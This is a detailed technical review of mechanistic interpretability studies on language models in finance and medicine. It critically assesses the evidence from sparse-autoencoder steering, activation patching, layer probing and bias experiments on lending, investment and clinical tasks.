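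These controls are better evidence of specificity than the paper's comparison of activations, which inherently favours steering. Steering adds a single direction at layer 20, while an instruction alters the activations from the first layer onwards. In that comparison, instructing the model to be 100% more risk-averse also changed the activations for other topics, by up to about half as much as for risk aversion.

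For single decisions like the choice of fund, the researchers set the steering strength α according to how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature, so that each step would move the probability by a planned amount. Many other directions could shift the choice if scaled the same way. The researchers did not steer along random directions of equal length, a comparison that would show how much of the effect is specific to risk aversion.

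The second application corrected a forecasting error. The model's forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate correlated at −0.40 with those of professional forecasters, mainly because it predicted a rise during the 2008 crisis. The explanation it generated was that investors would rush to buy safe Treasury bills and push rates up, but higher demand raises bill prices and lowers rates. Chen and colleagues strengthened the feature most closely tied to quantitative easing, the purchase of bonds by central banks. The model then predicted a fall, and its new explanation was that central banks cut rates in a crisis.

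Steering adds no facts, so the model must already have had some knowledge of how central banks respond, but that knowledge may not be stored in the feature. The researchers also chose the feature after seeing the error, and any feature that pushes answers towards "decrease" might have removed the false rise.

The largest test used 2.1 million Reuters news alerts about US companies from 2015 to 2024. The model classified 67.6% of them as good news for the share price. Turning down a feature for positive sentiment reduced this to 58.4%, and turning it up raised it to 77.4%. Prompts asking for less optimism cut this to 0.2% or less. A simulated strategy that bought the shares with good news and bet against the rest had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 4.24 with the feature unchanged and 4.51 with it turned down. These results are solid evidence that the feature influences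 financial judgements. But Neuronpedia describes it as capturing positive sentiment and appreciation in general, so it doesn't specifically represent financial knowledge.

### A credit-risk feature in a smaller model

Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, did similar work at the bank Barclays with the smaller Gemma-2B and an autoencoder with 16,384 features. To label a feature, they asked the model to explain the meaning of the word "X" and steered the feature at that word. For feature 471, the model described the financial risk attached to an organisation or person and the assessment of their creditworthiness. For feature 2691, the definition began "To give, yield, or produce". They list this feature as related to finance, though the description fits almost any kind of yield.

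They also grouped autoencoder features whose decoder directions were similar. One cluster concerned the stock market, another money, taxes and debt, and a third finance and banking but also health. The clusters contain no information about depth in the model, and the paper does not name the layer it used for them.

The main measured result comes from a set of sentences about companies. People had sorted the sentences into five classes, from very positive to very negative, according to what they implied for financial health or the ability to repay debt. Steering feature 471 raised the number of "very positive" sentences that the model classified correctly from 654 to 953. Nearly all of the gain came from sentences it had previously called "somewhat positive". Tatsat and Shater report improvement in every class, which counts against the explanation that steering just pushed the model towards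 stronger answers, because that would also have made it worse at recognising sentences that were only somewhat positive. They did not steer any other feature for comparison, so it is unclear whether the improvement had anything to do with credit risk.

Several of the paper's other examples are illustrations:

- Steering a feature for credit ratings and recovery raised the sentiment score of one sentence from 3 to 4. The sentence described a company with falling revenue but secure financing.
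- A proposed detector of biased loan decisions flagged three sentences and passed two. The authors had written hypothetical sentences to find its features.
- A system for reducing hallucinations looked up documents when finance features made up less than 20% of the total activation. The paper demonstrates it on one question about regulatory filings and says the threshold was chosen for illustration.

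### Features as inputs to forecasts

Researchers can also use features to make predictions without steering the model. *SAE-FiRE* (2025) selects features from transcripts of earnings calls to predict earnings surprises, and reports better results than its baselines. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the Reuters alerts to predict share prices. The resulting trading strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 5.22 with all 7,278 features, 3.84 with only the 50 most predictive features, and 3.67 with the model's ordinary activations.

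The features came from layer 20 and the ordinary activations from the final layer, so the comparison can't show whether the autoencoder isolated the financial content or the choice of layer made the difference. Activations from the middle of the model may be more useful for this task than those from the end, where the model is preparing to predict a word. Repeating the comparison with ordinary activations from layer 20 would distinguish these explanations, and using 7,278 features chosen at random would test whether the financial labels helped.

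### Doubts about the features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder must learn real features to score well. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The best-scoring of these versions kept each decoder direction close to its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). It scored 0.87 for how well labels predicted activations, against 0.90 for full training. On a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others, it scored 0.73, against 0.72 for full training.

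This baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, which is large for a space with thousands of dimensions. Completely fixed random directions did worse on the editing test, at 0.57 to 0.62, but still well enough to show that a respectable score is weak evidence of real features.

In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. One of the three was JumpReLU, the type that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma models and that both finance studies used. Specialist concepts are rare in general text, so an autoencoder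 trained on such text could easily miss them. If it had no feature for covered bonds, for example, that would not show that the model lacks the concept.

Labels can also look meaningful when the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can have labelling scores close to those for trained models. Even a random network passes on some information about the words in the text, so a feature can respond to "bank" and "loan" without reflecting any knowledge of banking.

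The sparsity setting is another source of error. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied how many features an autoencoder should have active per token, a number known as L0. If L0 is too low, the autoencoder mixes concepts that tend to occur together. In an artificial example with 50 known features, an average of 11 were active, but the autoencoder was allowed only five. The trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the correct features, so training favoured the wrong features. In financial text, a feature labelled "monetary policy" could similarly pick up part of "inflation", and steering it would change both.

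Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. They suggest checking how much the decoder directions overlap, since the overlap was smallest at the correct L0 in their artificial examples. The autoencoder in the Brain Scan appears to average about 81 active features per token, judging by its file name. Chen and colleagues do not report whether their topics or steering results hold at other settings.

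Defenders of the method accept much of this. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and do not reject autoencoders as such. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. They cite an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues in which, across 113 tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained directly on Gemma-2-9B's activations. In another evaluation, by Wu and colleagues, prompting worked better than steering for getting a model to include a given concept in its answer.

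That last result does not contradict Chen and colleagues, who wanted small, adjustable changes in a probability rather than an answer that mentions a concept. But choosing 46 topics in advance and looking for matching features relies on known concepts, and Peng and colleagues consider autoencoders less effective for that. Ranking features by how well they predict returns is closer to the use they recommend.

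### Readable at one layer or at most of them

The Brain Scan's features would not show that the model keeps its financial concepts in layer 20, even if every label were accurate. Information that layer 8 writes to the residual stream is still present at layer 20 unless something in between removes it. An autoencoder trained on layer 20 alone cannot separate what that layer contributed from what it received from earlier layers.

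Ahad, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *LAET*, looked at every layer, though their aim was to make training cheaper. They used three models with about two to four billion parameters and 23 datasets, including news sentiment, central bank statements and fraud. At each layer, they used a probe to predict the correct label from the activations at the last token. They then kept the layers whose scores were close to the best:

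score(layer) ≥ best score − 0.5·σ

σ is the standard deviation of the scores across layers. To be selected, a layer had to pass on both accuracy and a second measure, such as F1. Only the selected layers were trained, and they voted on the final answer.

Across four datasets, this rule kept 15 to 22 layers, and a looser rule based on one standard deviation kept 25 to 30. In a separate test of the settings, the best version used 17 layers. The parameter counts in that test match Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 32 layers, so about half of the model's layers were nearly as good as the best one. The paper does not list the layers selected for each task, but it reports that earlier layers were enough for yes-or-no questions, while tasks with more classes benefited from deeper ones.

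Not every task had a readable answer. Accuracy in predicting share price movements was often around 50% at every layer. Some of the fraud and bankruptcy datasets were so unbalanced that a model could reach high accuracy by always giving the same answer. On one fraud dataset, the final models had an accuracy of 1.00 but a Matthews correlation of zero. Their predictions did not distinguish fraud from normal transactions, so accuracy is of little use for selecting layers in such a case.

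Ahad and colleagues compare LAET with methods that train small added modules, but not with training all the layers, so its gain over full training is unknown. On a standard set of financial news sentences, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy was 0.89 with LAET and 0.86 with DoRA, one of the added-module methods. On headlines, it was 0.98 with LAET and 0.94 with DoRA. But the 17-layer version of LAET trained about two billion weights, far more than such modules contain, and it also used voting. Without a run that trained 17 randomly chosen layers, the results don't show that the choice of layers caused the improvement.

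A small experiment by Tatsat and Shater shows how an answer can emerge over several layers. They gave GPT-2 the beginning of a sentence about the share price of a company with good earnings, then used a technique called the logit lens to convert the residual stream after each layer into word scores. "Fall" scored higher than "rise" in layers 0 to 4, but "rise" scored higher from layer 5, most clearly in layers 9 and 10. However, the logit lens uses weights that GPT-2 learned for its final layer, so early layers may contain the right information in a form that the lens decodes incorrectly.

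Steering does not identify the layer where a concept sits either. When adding a direction at layer 20 changes the model's choice of investment, this shows that the 22 later layers can use that direction. The same direction, or a similar one, might work just as well at layer 12 or 28.

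## Patching activations during financial tasks

Activation patching uses only activations that the model produced on another prompt. Steering, by contrast, can create activations that no real prompt would produce when researchers choose a high steering strength. Two studies have applied patching to financial tasks, both with versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Work on newer models has mostly used related methods.

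### How patching works

A full patching experiment compares three runs. In the first, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and saves its activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt of the same length that leads to a different answer. The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the one saved from the clean run.

*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow if-then rules in a prompt, measures the effect as the share of the output difference that the patch recovers:

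R = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

D is the score (or logit) of the clean answer minus the score of the corrupted answer. R is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the whole difference.

Take the invented companies Acme and Birch again, with invented numbers and a model of 48 layers. The clean prompt is "The CEO of Acme is" and the corrupted prompt is "The CEO of Birch is", so D is the score of "Jones" minus the score of "Lindqvist". Suppose D is 5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run, and the researcher tries four patches, one at a time:

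| Invented example: where the patch goes | D after the patch | R |
|---|---|---|
| Company name, after layer 10 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Final token "is", after layer 10 | −4 | 0.10 |
| Company name, after layer 40 | −4.5 | 0.05 |
| Final token "is", after layer 40 | 4.5 | 0.95 |

After layer 10, the vector at the company's name still holds most of the information that determines the answer. By layer 40, attention has copied that information to the final token. The two high shares add up to more than 1 because they measure the same information before and after it is copied.

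The high share at the final token would appear in almost any task. The model computes its answer from that token's last vector, so replacing the vector after the last layer gives R = 1 by definition. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found the same shift in three open models that had to complete a sentence with the previous sentence's subject. Patches worked best at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

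R can also be misleading when a patch breaks the model. If the patch garbled the output so badly that both names scored the same, D would be 0 and R would be 0.5, even though the patch had restored nothing. *Test, then Route* therefore counts an answer as changed only if the two candidate answers still have a combined probability of at least 30%.

### Causal tracing

The financial studies took their method from Meng, Bau and colleagues, who called it causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their corrupted run used the same prompt as the clean run, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", but added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. They tested 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

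The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. When Meng and colleagues restored only the output of MLP blocks at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also froze the MLP blocks in their corrupted state, so a restored vector could not affect them. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while freezing attention had no similar effect. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the final token.

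A second group of strong effects appeared at the final token in the last layers. Meng and colleagues called these "unsurprising", for the reason given above.

The design suits factual recall because the noise hides only the subject. Any activation that restores the answer "Seattle" must carry information about the Space Needle, whose location isn't in the prompt. This doesn't establish whether tracing also predicts where to edit a fact.

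### Fair-lending complaints in GPT-2 Small

US fair-lending laws forbid lenders to discriminate on grounds such as sex, race or disability. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models with Applications to the Financial Services* (Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan, 2024), a study from the card company Discover, tested whether GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, could spot possible violations. In one of the study's eight prompts, a customer complains of being refused a higher credit line "because I'm a single mother". The prompt then asks whether this is a fair-lending violation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

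The model scored "Yes" above "No" on all eight prompts, by 0.81 on average, which made "Yes" about 2.3 times as likely. But "Yes" was the correct answer every time, so a model that tends to answer "Yes" to any question of this form would have done just as well.

To find the parts responsible, Golgoon and colleagues first used direct logit attribution, which relies on the residual stream being a sum. Leaving out the final rescaling step, the difference between the two answers splits into one term per part of the model:

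score("Yes") − score("No") = Σ o_c · (u_Yes − u_No)

Here o_c is what part c adds to the stream at the last token, and u_Yes and u_No are the vectors the model uses to score the two words. A positive term means the part pushes towards "Yes". Heads 11.4 (head 4 in layer 11, counting from zero), 8.9 and 6.3 pushed hardest towards "Yes", and heads 0.6, 11.0 and 10.7 towards "No". The MLP blocks in layers 2 and 4 also raised the score for "Yes" considerably. Since no prompt had "No" as its answer, these terms could reflect a general preference for "Yes" as easily as a judgement about lending.

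The method also misses indirect effects, because a head gets no credit for what later heads do with the information it passes on. The researchers therefore turned to patching, with four pairs of prompts. In each clean prompt, a man with a credit score of 600 qualifies for a loan of $80,000, and a woman with the same income and a score of 800 qualifies for $40,000. The question is whether this is a gender-based violation. The corrupted prompt replaces the woman with a man called Joe and leaves the rest unchanged.

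GPT-2 Small barely distinguished the two cases. On the clean prompts, "Yes" led "No" by between 0.010 and 0.164. The average lead of 0.089 corresponds to odds of about 52 to 48. On the corrupted prompts, "No" led by between 0.072 and 0.207. A patch could therefore recover a gap of only about 0.2 on average, compared with 10 in the invented example, and a small disturbance can produce a large share of such a narrow gap.

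Patching the residual stream had most of its effect at five places: the woman's name both times it appeared, the word "She", the word "gender" in the question, and the end of the prompt. Information from the first appearance of the name began to reach the end of the prompt around layers 5 and 6. Among the later attention heads, 10.2, 10.7 and 11.3 moved the answer towards "Yes", while 9.6 and 10.6 moved it towards "No". Head 10.2 mattered mainly because of the content it copied and less because of which tokens it attended to.

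Head 10.7 pushed towards "No" according to direct logit attribution but towards "Yes" according to patching. Both results can be right. Attribution measured the head's total direct effect on the first set of prompts. Patching measured how the head's effect, including its effect through later layers, changed when one applicant's gender was changed to female. A head that always pushes towards "No", but less strongly when the text mentions a woman, would produce both results.

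Patching worked mostly at words that differ between the prompts or refer to the difference. This fits a mechanism that carries the applicant's gender to the end of the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model compared the loans with the credit scores. A useful extra test would give the woman the lower credit score, so that the score could explain her smaller loan. If the same heads still moved the answer towards "Yes", they would be detecting a woman in the text rather than unequal treatment. Golgoon and colleagues describe their work as a first step, and recommend testing larger models and using prompts that produce bigger differences.

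### Arithmetic errors in GPT-2 XL

Mirajkar (2025), in *Dissecting the Ledger*, patched activations in GPT-2 XL on questions from ConvFinQA, a dataset of conversations about the figures in company reports. Patches at the tokens of the input numbers had effects spread across layers 12 to 30, which Mirajkar interprets as the calculation stage. The largest single effect was at the final token in layer 46, which he interprets as a second stage, where the model gathers the results.

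Patching produces a peak at the final token in one of the last layers in nearly any task. Mirajkar's peak, at layer 46, was also very small, a change of 0.0073 in the probability of the correct answer, or less than one percentage point. In the same model, Meng and colleagues recovered 8.7 points of a fact's probability by restoring one vector after layer 15. A patch as late as layer 46 should recover most of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, so the small peak suggests that the correct answer was hardly more likely in the clean run. The paper doesn't report that difference or explain how the corrupted prompts were made, and its averaged results come from only five prompts.

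Mirajkar then set the contribution of layer 46 to zero. The probability of the model's wrong answer fell from 0.0522 to 0.0095, a drop of 81.8%, which the paper presents as proof that the layer is a bottleneck in a "liar circuit". But the paper doesn't report what happened to correct answers. The layers after 46 learned to work with its output, so removing it could make any confident prediction less confident, true or false. The paper also doesn't test another layer for comparison, and removing layer 45 or 47 might have had the same effect. Finally, the wrong answer could have become less likely without the right one replacing it.

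There may have been few correct answers to test. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 XL could not produce the right results even on the paper's simple arithmetic problems, and patching cannot locate a working calculation in a model that cannot do the sum. The model's leading numerical guess came closer to the right size in the middle and later layers, then moved away again near the end.

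Studies of arithmetic in newer models avoid this problem. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) uses only pairs of additions that the model gets right without a patch. It counts a patch as successful only if the model then gives the exact sum from the other prompt, a much stricter test than a small rise in probability. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) patches individual attention heads while the model continues number sequences. Neither paper uses financial prompts, but the same designs would work with revenues and costs, because current models can do the calculations. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), a test of financial calculation, all the models other than Llama scored above 87% on the easy and medium questions.

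Mirajkar also trained a probe on layer 46 to tell correct calculations from wrong ones. He wrote the training questions about revenue and cost, and the test questions concerned opening and closing share prices. The probe was right 98% of the time. Testing on a new topic was sensible, but both topics involve a simple calculation with two numbers, so the questions may have been nearly identical apart from the nouns. The paper doesn't report how many questions he used or what share of the answers were correct. It also doesn't report results for a probe on another layer or on shuffled labels. Without these controls, we can't rule out that the probe was responding to wording or numbers that happened to coincide with errors.

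### Preferring the company that comes first

A model comparing two investments should give the same answer whichever it reads first. Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, tested this on three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They asked each model which of two companies was the better investment, covering all 306 ordered pairs of 18 large US technology and media firms. They varied the criterion (such as growth, dividends or risk), the wording of the question and the style of adviser the model should imitate. With three repeats, each model gave 73,440 answers.

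The main measure is the probability of choosing a company when it comes first minus the probability when it comes second. With the standard wording, the typical gap was between 62 and 83 percentage points in the smallest model and between 23 and 83 in the 7B model. In the 14B model, it was within about two points of zero for eight of the ten criteria, but 8 points for financial health and 28 for risk. A different wording reduced the gap for risk to 6 points. Telling the model to be a conservative adviser produced a gap of −49 points for growth, a strong preference for the company in second place.

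The study also reports a standardised effect size, r, which was between 0.82 and 0.87 for the two smaller models. The highest possible value is about 0.87, so nearly all comparisons in these models shifted in the same direction. Because r measures how consistent the shifts are, not how large, it could still reach 0.5 in the 14B model for criteria where the typical gap was close to zero.

Dimino and colleagues looked for the source of the bias by using a form of direct logit attribution and switching off attention heads one at a time. They left activation patching for future work. The bias was strongest in layers 12 to 24 of the two smaller models and layers 32 to 48 of the largest. However, they converted the whole residual stream into word scores at each layer instead of separating what each layer added. These scores usually grow towards the end of a model as the answer takes shape, so a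 late peak is weak evidence that the bias starts there.

Dimino and colleagues got more specific results from ablations, which they used to identify five heads in each of the smaller models and 13 in the largest that contributed to the bias across criteria and wordings. In the 14B model, these heads were all in layers 25 to 36. They conclude that the wording of a prompt doesn't change which heads carry the bias, but their figures support a weaker conclusion, since only 40% to 46% of the most influential heads were the same for both wordings. They did not report whether switching off the shared heads together removed the bias, or whether the model could still compare companies afterwards.

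These heads probably have little to do with finance. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the same kind of bias to two components of nearly all language models, attention limited to earlier tokens and the way models encode word order. Running the ablations on pairs of films or restaurants would show whether any of the heads are specific to investments.

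### Steering financial decisions in newer models

Two studies from 2026 intervene in more recent open models, but they add something to the activations instead of copying them from another run. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, gave five models equal amounts of good and bad news about 427 companies and asked whether to buy or sell. They scored each model's overall leaning as

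π = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

Qwen3-8B's score started at 0.575, a strong tendency to buy. The researchers then lowered the activation of a single MLP neuron in layer 23 of 36 by a fixed amount at every token, which brought the score to −0.010 and changed 29.6% of the decisions. In each of the five models, they found a neuron in the middle or later layers that could move the score smoothly up and down. On seven other tests, including one of calculations from financial reports, no model's score changed by more than 1.6 percentage points.

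These are good control tasks, and they show that researchers can change a model's tendency to buy without much effect on its financial arithmetic. The results are weaker evidence that the tendency is located in one neuron. Raising or lowering a neuron's activation by a fixed amount adds a fixed multiple of its value vector to the residual stream. The intervention is therefore a form of steering, and it would work even if the neuron normally had no role in the decision. Park and colleagues list five neurons across three layers of Qwen3-8B that gave good control, four of which could move the score from −1 to 1.

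In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans. Google's Gemma-3-12B approved about 27% of each group. At each layer, the researchers calculated the average difference between the activations for the two groups, then added a multiple of it to the activations for individual applications.

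Pushing activations in layers 18 to 24 of 48 strongly enough towards the average for Black names turned nearly all of 32 approvals for White applicants into rejections. The same method had little effect in earlier or later layers, and pushes in the other direction rarely changed a decision. As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann used vectors for the differences between names from the same group, which had much less effect. But these vectors were also much shorter, so the push was weaker. Rescaling the vectors to equal length would make the comparison fairer.

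The location did not carry over to other models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the sensitive layers were later and the effect was strongest for Black applicants. In Llama-3.1-8B, the push made the output incoherent, and the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below 0.5. The few decisions that changed therefore mean little.

The results for Gemma also show that information can be present in a layer where it has little effect. The difference between the groups kept growing until just before the last layer, yet adding it to the late layers changed almost nothing. Adding the difference from layer 46 at layer 24 reversed all 32 approvals, at a quarter of the highest strength setting. Part of this effect is again due to length, because the late vectors are longer. Even so, a probe that found this information in layer 46 would not have found a place where the model uses it.

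### Steps of a task and stored knowledge

Patching can only find what differs between two runs. In the fair-lending pairs, the difference is the gender of the second applicant, which is stated in the prompt. In ConvFinQA, the figures are also in the prompt, and the weights supply a procedure for combining them. Comparing both orders of the same two companies cancels out most of the effect of Qwen's stored information about them and leaves the effect of position.

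All three tasks require some stored financial knowledge. Answering the fair-lending question properly, for example, requires knowing what the law forbids. But both prompts in a pair require the same knowledge, so patching is likely to miss it. Suppose an MLP block in layer 6 retrieves the rule that lenders may not discriminate by sex, and does so equally well whether the second applicant is Mary or Joe. Copying the block's output from one run to the other would change nothing, so the block would look irrelevant.

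To find the rule, a researcher would have to pair prompts that differ in what the model must recall. For example, one customer could be refused credit for being disabled and another for missing three payments. Only the first reason is illegal, and the model must recall this because it isn't in the prompt. For facts about companies, the Acme and Birch prompts already have the right form. Researchers have done more of this kind of work with medical knowledge.

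Even with a well-chosen pair, a part of the model may look important because it collects or amplifies a signal from earlier layers, while the weights that produce the signal are elsewhere. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to address this by copying weights instead of activations. They give the same prompt to a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions, and copy the weights of one head or neuron at a time from the trained version into the base model. Then they check how much of the trained version's internal signal for following the instruction appears in the base model.

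By this test, the likely sources were in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered the signal and passed it on. Sun and colleagues studied only instruction following, and their method can locate only what the further training changed. The same method could be used to compare a general model with a version trained on financial text, separating the weights that supply new financial knowledge from the later parts that only pass it on.

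## Layer maps of medical knowledge

Medicine suits layer mapping because it has many short facts with fixed answers, such as the usual drug for a disease, and official lists that group diseases and drugs. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) mapped five open models in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, a paper from the company Lumos AI that appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference. The models were Meta's Llama3.3-70B, Google's Gemma3-27B and its medical version MedGemma-27B, Alibaba's Qwen-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers used four methods to score every layer on five topics: patients' ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and drug doses.

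### Four ways to score a layer

**Clustering** measures whether activations fall into medical groups. The researchers ran sentences such as "A patient was diagnosed with COPD" through the model and used an algorithm called UMAP to compress each layer's activations to 30 numbers per sentence. UMAP tries to keep neighbours close together and is less faithful to longer distances. They then calculated a silhouette score for each sentence:

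s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a sentence's average distance to the other sentences in its group, such as lung diseases, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and separate. A score of 0 means the sentence is as close to another group as to its own, and a negative score means it is closer to the other group. Ages form a scale rather than groups, so for ages the researchers measured how closely the activations follow a line.

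**Gradient saliency** is the slope of the model's error with respect to its weights. The researchers gave the model a question with a known answer and calculated ∂log L/∂w for every weight w, where L is the training loss on that answer. They then averaged the result over each layer. A high value means a tiny change to the layer's weights would noticeably change the prediction. It does not show what removing the layer would do, because a layer can be essential and still have a slope near zero if its effect has levelled off. Dai and colleagues reduced this problem in BERT by adding up the slopes as the activation increased from zero to its normal value, while the medical maps use the slope at a single point. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes related failures in methods that estimate patching effects from slopes, including effects that cancel out.

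**Layer removal** replaces a layer with the identity function, so the residual stream passes through unchanged. The model then answers a question such as "A patient takes Metformin. What are the side effects?" and GPT-4o rates the damage from 1 (none) to 10 (gibberish). The rating doesn't distinguish between losing medical knowledge and losing the ability to write sentences.

**Activation patching** works the same way here as in the financial studies. In one pair of prompts, the first describes a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath, and the expected answer is angina. The second describes a patient with chest pain and coughing, and the expected answer is pneumonia.

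To combine the four methods into a map, Marinescu and colleagues smoothed the scores across neighbouring layers. For saliency, removal and patching, they marked at most three intervals where the score was above its 75th percentile. For clustering, they marked the interval where the score rose fastest.

The percentile rule selects roughly a quarter of the layers whether or not any of them stands out. If three methods each picked a random quarter of Llama's 80 layers, at least two of them would still agree on about 12 layers, so some overlap on the map isn't evidence that those layers stand out.

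### The map of Llama3.3-70B

The table gives the layer ranges that the researchers read from the map and the layer where the groups were most distinct. Layers are numbered from 0 to 79.

| Topic | Layers on the map | Layer with the best silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 | – |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 | 63 |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 | 58 |
| Drugs | 15–45 | 78 (by medical specialty) |
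| Drug doses | 0–40, inconclusive | – |

Marinescu and colleagues conclude that Llama stores most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their work as showing that specialised concepts sit in distinct layers, but their map separates the topics less clearly than that. The ranges for symptoms and drugs overlap from layer 15 to layer 40, and the later range for diseases lies within that overlap.

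The silhouette scores also peak well into the second half of the layers. The clustering result appears earlier on the map only because the rule selects the steepest rise. That is a reasonable way to find where the groups begin to form, but layer 58 would be better for reading a diagnosis from the activations.

In GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, most analyses pointed to the second half of the network. The methods' results also varied by model. Saliency was highest in the last layers of the two Gemma models, the first layer of Qwen and layers 15 to 22 of GPT-OSS. Removing a layer severely damaged the Gemma models but generally did little damage to Llama and GPT-OSS, whether the layer was early or late, so the percentile rule's intervals for those two models must have been based on small differences.

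The results on drug doses are the hardest to interpret. In one pair of prompts, the model has to predict whether a patient who took amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, will be stable or dead. The dose is 5 mg in one prompt and 100 mg in the other. Patching scores normally lie between 0 and 1, but the average across Llama's layers was 2.20, and Qwen's best layer scored 7.33 with an uncertainty of 12.29. As with GPT-2 Small on the fair-lending prompts, the models may have given nearly the same answer in both runs, which would inflate the score.

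The four methods may disagree partly because their prompts involved different tasks, which a model could handle in different layers even if every method were perfect. For age, the clustering prompts were sentences like "He is 20 years old", the saliency prompt asked for the legal age of adulthood, and the removal prompt asked how long people live around the world. The patching prompts asked for the likely cause of memory problems in a patient aged 75 or 5.

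### Ages, disease stages and drug groups

The researchers ran the age sentences for every age from 1 to 100. At layer 37 of Llama, they found a jump between 17 and 18, which they interpret as a boundary between minors and adults. They also call the model's encoding of age non-linear because the compressed activations bend and sometimes change direction. But a straight-line fit to the same compressed activations explained 98% of the variation in age, averaged over Llama's layers. UMAP compression can itself introduce bends and gaps, so a fit to the original activations would be a better test. Testing sentences such as "He has 18 coins" would show whether the jump is related to age or only to the numbers.

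For disease progression, the researchers wrote nine sentences for each of four diseases, from perfect health to death. In Llama, some late stages lay closer to "healthy" than earlier stages did, a pattern the researchers call circular. The wording of the sentences may partly explain this. In the Parkinson's series, the healthy stage reads "Someone is healthy with no symptoms", and the stage most often closest to it reads "Someone is unable to walk without assistance". The five stages between them all use "has" or "experiences" instead of "is". Testing several paraphrases of each stage would show whether the pattern depends on the disease or on the verb.

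Llama's activations grouped drugs more clearly by medical specialty (a silhouette score of 0.19) than by mechanism of action (0.07). The uncertainties were 0.13 and 0.08, so the evidence for this difference is weak. In GPT-OSS the two scores were equal, and in the other models they differed by no more than 0.03.

In the strangest result, the Gemma models' activations for different prompts collapsed into nearly the same place in the middle layers and spread out again later. Marinescu and colleagues suspect that the models may be wasting capacity there. A possible cause is an effect that Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in several model families, including an older Gemma, in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. In the middle layers, the vector of the first token, which marks the start of the text, can become thousands of times longer than usual. If its squared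 length is c times the combined squared length of all the other tokens' vectors, a single direction must account for at least c/(c + 1) of the activations' total squared length, or about 91% when c = 10.

This would cause a collapse on the medical maps if the projected activations included the first token, whose vector is nearly the same for every prompt. It can't be the whole explanation, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very large first-token vectors in Llama3 8B too, and the larger Llama on the maps did not collapse.

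### Disease categories at every depth

Whatever the cause, the collapse probably did not erase the medical information. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) studied eleven Qwen and Gemma models, including versions of Gemma3-27B and MedGemma-27B. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries that professional coders had sorted into 17 broad disease categories, such as circulatory and respiratory. In each layer, the researchers looked for the sparse autoencoder feature that best distinguished each category from the rest.

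They measured success by AUC, the probability that a note from the category activates the feature more than a note from outside it (0.5 is chance). At the best depth, single features scored 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. Scores were almost as high at every other depth the autoencoders covered, including the earliest layers.

The features were almost inactive on short texts about geography, sport and food, a control that the five-model maps lack. They also responded less to bare diagnoses than to full notes. Only two or three of the ten best features for a category were active on a label such as "acute myocardial infarction". Vaidyanathan and colleagues take this as evidence that the features represent the patient's situation and not just the vocabulary. But a full note also gives a feature hundreds more words to respond to, so it would be fairer to compare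 notes and labels of equal length.

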